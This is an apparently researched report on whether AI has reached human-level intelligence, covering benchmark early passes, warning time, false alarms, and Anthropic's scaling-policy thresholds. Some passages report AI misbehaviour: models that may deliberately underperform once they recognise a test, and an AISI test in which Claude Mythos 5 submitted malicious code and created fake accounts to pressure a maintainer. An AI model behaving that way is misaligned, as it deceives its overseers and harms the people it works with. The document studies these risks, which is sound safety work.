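In the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing evidence is enough to answer yes. The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and argue that people should not demand more of machines than of each other. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive.

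*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* uses three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as an Olympiad gold medal and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific work, which the paper doesn't require because very few people ever do it. The paper concludes that the leading models meet the first two levels. For the first, it cites a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The mathematical proofs that AI has found since then arguably reach the third level, at least in one field.

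Chen and colleagues also answer several common objections, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes along with philosophers' responses. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. To the objection that models do not set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked a question. To the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. They accuse sceptics of "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements".

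Another objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this claim by describing invented languages to five models. The languages had features that are rare or absent in real ones, and the researchers gave no examples of correct output, so imitating familiar text would often produce a wrong answer. Some models did much better than others, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations exactly matched the answer key. This is good evidence that models can apply unfamiliar rules, though the researchers do not claim that it amounts to human-level understanding.

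Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the argument wrongly equates high scores with flexible, reliable performance in new situations, which is what AGI originally meant. They cite a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers, a difference that a test recording only the verdicts would not have shown.

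Parts of their reply are weaker. They dismiss AI's solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of the problems were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture are not obscure. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and even if it proves right, the reason may be that companies are slow to use a capable system.

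Several philosophers responding on Daily Nous found the article's definition inconsistent. Daniel Story points out that it defines general intelligence by the tasks people can do, but then calls it biased to count tasks that need a body. Will Conner thinks that general intelligence may require forming new goals when circumstances change, and that the comparison with an oracle does not address this.

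Tim Maudlin agrees that we judge other people by their behaviour, but objects that we also know they are human. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they learn that many people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, we can infer less from a model's exam result than from a person's, and the correlations between benchmarks only partly make up for this.

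Maudlin also argues that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This argument is about what intelligence is, and it matters less to someone who wants to know what a system can do.

*Turing cycles* (2026), another response to the Nature article, argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the first models to reach high benchmark scores may be generally capable in one sense and not in another. By this report's definition, they probably were not generally capable in February 2026. The leading models could answer expert questions in many fields, but none had succeeded on more than 4.2% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are a small and deliberately difficult sample of human work, but all of them are digital and a person had completed each one, so a model's lack of a body or of its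 own goals cannot explain the failures.

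## What early passes mean for warning signs and the timing of risk

A model that fails most freelance projects may still be dangerous. AI could become able to help cause a catastrophe before or after the date when it can do most of what skilled people do. If systems tend to pass hard tests before they are generally capable, forecasters should change their estimate of that date after a first pass by less than the score suggests. The risk of catastrophe depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, and a model may have one of those long before it is generally capable.

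An early pass can also be a useful warning. If models usually pass a test two years before they have the ability it's meant to measure, people who heed the warning get two years to prepare, provided progress doesn't speed up.

### How long the notice lasts

Suppose that the first model to pass some test can complete programming tasks that take people three hours, that the dangerous level is 96 hours, and that companies and governments need 18 months to prepare. The time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks models can complete, then has to double five times to reach the dangerous level. Lifland expected about as many doublings between the saturation of RE-Bench and month-long projects. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

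| Pace of progress | Notice | After 18 months of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 210 days | 34½ months | 16½ months to spare |
| A doubling every 135 days | 22 months | 4 months to spare |
| 135 days for two doublings, then twice as fast | 15½ months | 2½ months late |
| Twice as fast from the start | 11 months | 7 months late |

When the pace doubles partway through, nothing looks wrong for the first nine months. People then think they have 13 months left, but they have less than seven. They may also be slow to notice the change, because a new model's scores reflect research that finished some time earlier. AI could speed up the preparations too. A model that writes code quickly can help build safeguards, but it can't do much to shorten a parliamentary debate.

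The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic has already shortened forecasters' timelines. In August 2026, Kokotajlo had the shortest estimate in the group, and even he gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. The shortest estimate of the time left had therefore fallen from about two years to at most slightly more than one.

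The notice would shrink further if AI's help with research kept growing. Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress overall. New methods account for only part of progress, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast, and finding them takes experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally, then

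speed of finding methods = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, because new methods also get harder to find over time. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation puts AI far beyond human ability within a year.

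Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the full automation of AI research now looks closer, but treats the runaway acceleration that might follow as a separate question. The pace of progress has doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments. This refutes the strongest claims that such a shortage will hold research back, but one could still come later. Some new methods may also work only in much larger models, which take time and money to train. Warning time could therefore fall by half and then stop shrinking.

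### False alarms and late ones

When the first model passes a benchmark, forecasters can err by warning of harm that doesn't follow or by waiting until the danger has arrived.

Early passes make false alarms likely, because new hard benchmarks keep appearing and each will have a first model to pass it. If every first pass sets off an alarm, most alarms will be false, and people will learn to ignore them. Suppose, for illustration, that after each false alarm a fifth of the people who still respond stop doing so. After five false alarms, only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the original group would respond to a sixth alarm, even if it were real.

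A late warning leaves no time to build safeguards or test whether they work. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that starts building safeguards only once a dangerous model exists could be exposed until it has built them and found their faults.

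False alarms and missed warnings usually do different amounts of harm. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million in damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that damage is above 1%. This favours early alarms, but the calculation leaves out the attention and patience people lose with each false one. The best way to limit that loss is probably to match the response to the strength of the evidence, because people lose less patience over five needless safeguard checks than over five needless evacuations.

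### Whether any event could be an agreed alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that no event before AGI will persuade everyone that it is time to act. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

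Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky thinks signs of AGI will always be more like the smoke. People don't know how much intelligence each task requires, and machines will first succeed at the impressive tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. This is the same selection effect, applied to tasks instead of systems. After any success, somebody can therefore say that the task turned out to be easy, and will often be right. Like Togelius, Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory had mainly taught people about chess. AlphaGo seemed better evidence of progress because its methods were more general, but nobody could tell from one planet's history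 how many years usually separate a machine's victory at Go from AGI.

Even experts may not see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build a working aircraft. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another suggested scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas. No one else answered. Scores on the schemas were 50–60% at the time, and they jumped within months but did not reach 80%.

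Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied that people don't usually escape danger this way, even from fires. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing, and people whose companions stayed calm still didn't leave. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, in a restaurant that customers had been unwilling to leave, some apparently because they wanted to finish their meals or pay. Grace also quotes someone who expects to sit through a real fire one day because the alarm in their building goes off so often.

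Grace thinks people mostly come to act on a danger gradually. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for others to act. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. If most people believed the world was flat, they could change their minds without a single decisive event.

Events since then fit Grace's account fairly well. In a 2026 forum post, *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a software engineer feels ready to declare a personal alarm, more than three years after first considering it. The reasons include an instruction at work to stop writing code, an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem and the first notable scores on ARC-AGI-3. Each is open to argument, but together they were enough to convince the engineer. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,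 called on the industry in September to slow down.

In his essay, Yudkowsky expected that people might feel free to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. People have said this openly for several years, so either he was wrong about this or AGI is very close. He was right that disagreement would persist, since serious researchers in 2026 disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

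Grace suggests that alarms may also help by giving cautious people something to point to besides their own judgement, much as a reading from a medical device helps a hypochondriac whom nobody believes. This applies well to benchmarks, because an employee who wants to delay a release will find it easier to cite a score the company named in advance than to describe a feeling of unease.

### Scores in company safety frameworks

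AI companies have written thresholds of this kind into their safety policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were well short of every danger threshold, or if they had passed one and Anthropic had already put stronger safeguards in place and reassessed the model. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each capability level with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. They call the February 2026 version the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic (2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

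Under a policy like this, a low score is usually enough to rule out a danger, while a high score leads to safeguards or further study. A small calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could really help someone with a dangerous task. A model with that ability passes the test 90% of the time. One without it still passes 30% of the time, thanks to test-specific skill. Then

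chance of real ability after a fail = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 1.6%

chance of real ability after a pass = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

If the model fails, the developer can reasonably release it with ordinary safeguards. If it passes, it still probably lacks the ability, but few people would accept a 25% chance of a serious danger without acting.

The low score is reassuring only because models with the ability rarely fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's early results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a poor harness can hide a great deal of ability. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. If capable models failed half the time for either reason, a model that failed would still have a 7.4% chance of having the ability, not much lower than the developer's initial estimate of 10%.

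It is also hard to measure how models behave when they can recognise tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the situation as a test more often. They may have better values, or only be better at spotting tests. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but a more realistic test of harmful behaviour is also more likely to do real harm. The institute says no harm resulted in this case.

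Tests also stop being useful for ruling out danger once every new model passes them. By February 2026 models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Even a unanimous survey of that size would be weak evidence, because if one in ten staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. In August Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low, but the blogger who wrote about the classifier gap thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

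### Anthropic's AI R&D threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold meant to show when AI has begun to transform AI R&D, which depends on the pace of progress as well as on what a single model can do. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, there are two ways to reach it, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes both. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

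The other is a doubling of the pace, so that a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

| 2026 | Document | Position |
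|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | The acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| August | The private version of the report | The best estimate is just below 2, but it is plausibly higher |
| 5 November | METR's review of the report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
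| 10 November | Anthropic's filing to sell shares | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Brinsa describes how the public and private versions of the August report differ. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

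In the November filing, Anthropic said it had based its judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is compatible with the previous day's statement about Claude Mythos 5.2, because that statement concerned one model and not the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic had a good reason to count expected progress. It warned investors in October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added a week later that this had already occurred. A warning based on benchmark trends will come only after the research that produced those trends is over.

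The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also stopped METR from publishing some evidence, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. Outside evaluators could at least examine the earlier disagreement over whether the factor was 1.97 or 2.

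The warning was also easy to miss. Anthropic's statement appeared in the second amendment to a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Such a filing is a poor way to make sure that everyone knows about the warning and knows that everyone else does too. METR's estimate got more publicity, since AP (2026) reported it on the day it came out.

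Reaching the threshold did not trigger a pause, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' values and better testing of its safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. So the warning may well have come in time, but people outside the company have little influence over how it responds.

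### Danger from a few abilities

A model can contribute to a harm with only some of the abilities the harm requires, because people can supply the rest. A criminal who already knows how to choose victims and launder money may need AI only to find a way into a computer system. The model that helps could be bad at most unrelated tasks. The danger of a narrow system depends on which ability it has, and Deep Blue was harmless because nobody can do much damage with chess.

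Lifland and colleagues worry most about AI's ability to do AI R&D. They give only a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but the danger they describe begins earlier, with an AI system that is superhuman at AI research. They believe that companies are not on track to give such a system reliable values, and that using one with bad values to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the method for training it. The most important mistakes might therefore happen before any AI is generally capable.

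The evidence in biology is less alarming so far. The laboratory trial suggested only a modest benefit for beginners, although it doesn't show how much a trained virologist would gain from the same models.

The best recent example from hacking involves PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

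The models did not have to be generally capable to help find these flaws, and a flaw in such common software can expose a large part of the web at once. In this case the people who used the models reported what they found, but attackers could use similar models to find flaws and would not report them.

By 26 October, however, SC Media UK (2026), in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, had reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The quick fixes and restrictions on access may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on ordinary websites than people feared. Five days is also a short time, and a careful attacker would try to avoid notice. The case is good evidence that AI can help uncover a serious danger, but weaker evidence about how much damage would follow.

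Anthropic's August report covers automated research and biological and chemical weapons, but leaves hacking out of its main threats. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough to include, but thinks a company has to deal with it in practice. The events of October support his criticism.

### Whether institutions set the pace

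Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. The software industry offers some support for this, since a huge increase in code has led to only a small increase in releases. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If most effects of AI have to pass through institutions like this, people will have much more notice of them than they would expect from benchmark scores.

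This applies well to some risks, such as sudden mass unemployment or a society that can no longer manage without AI. It applies less well to harms that don't require anyone's permission. An attacker can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to approve it. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research as soon as it exists, because they are their own customers. Research still has other limits, including the shortage of computing power that Davidson considers possible.

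Slow institutions can even make an attack worse. The PHP fixes protected a website only after somebody installed them, and many organisations take weeks to install updates. The same slowness that delays a hospital's use of AI can leave its old software open to attack. Kapoor and colleagues' own proposal for making society more resilient would help here, whether or not they are right about the pace of change.

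### On hearing of a first high score

If a model becomes the first to beat human experts on a new hacking test, it is probably ahead of its rivals on many other tests too, but that score alone should make a forecaster expect general capability only slightly sooner. The forecaster should look for the model's results on different kinds of tasks, especially long ones without an answer key, and find out whether the developer tried many versions or could have trained on similar questions.

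The forecast about hacking itself should change more. With the earlier numbers, one pass raises the chance of real ability from 10% to 25%. A pass on a second test with the same error rates raises it to 50%, if the two tests don't reward the same test-specific skill. The most useful second test would use real software whose flaws nobody knows yet.

Some precautions are cheap enough to take before that result arrives. The developer can limit who has access to the model, and organisations can install security updates faster than usual, and they can reverse both steps if the first score turns out to mean little. Expensive measures, such as replacing old computer systems throughout a government, need stronger evidence but also take the longest. The forecaster should therefore estimate how much notice there will be at the current pace and at double that pace, and compare the shorter estimate with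 the time the work will take. If replacing the systems takes two years and the shorter estimate is eleven months, the government has to begin planning while it is still uncertain whether the model can do what the score suggests.

It also helps to write down at the start what would count as a false alarm. If the model finds nothing serious in six months of tests on real software, the forecaster should lower the estimate and say so as publicly as they raised it. People are more likely to listen to a forecaster's later warnings if the forecaster has withdrawn one that proved wrong.
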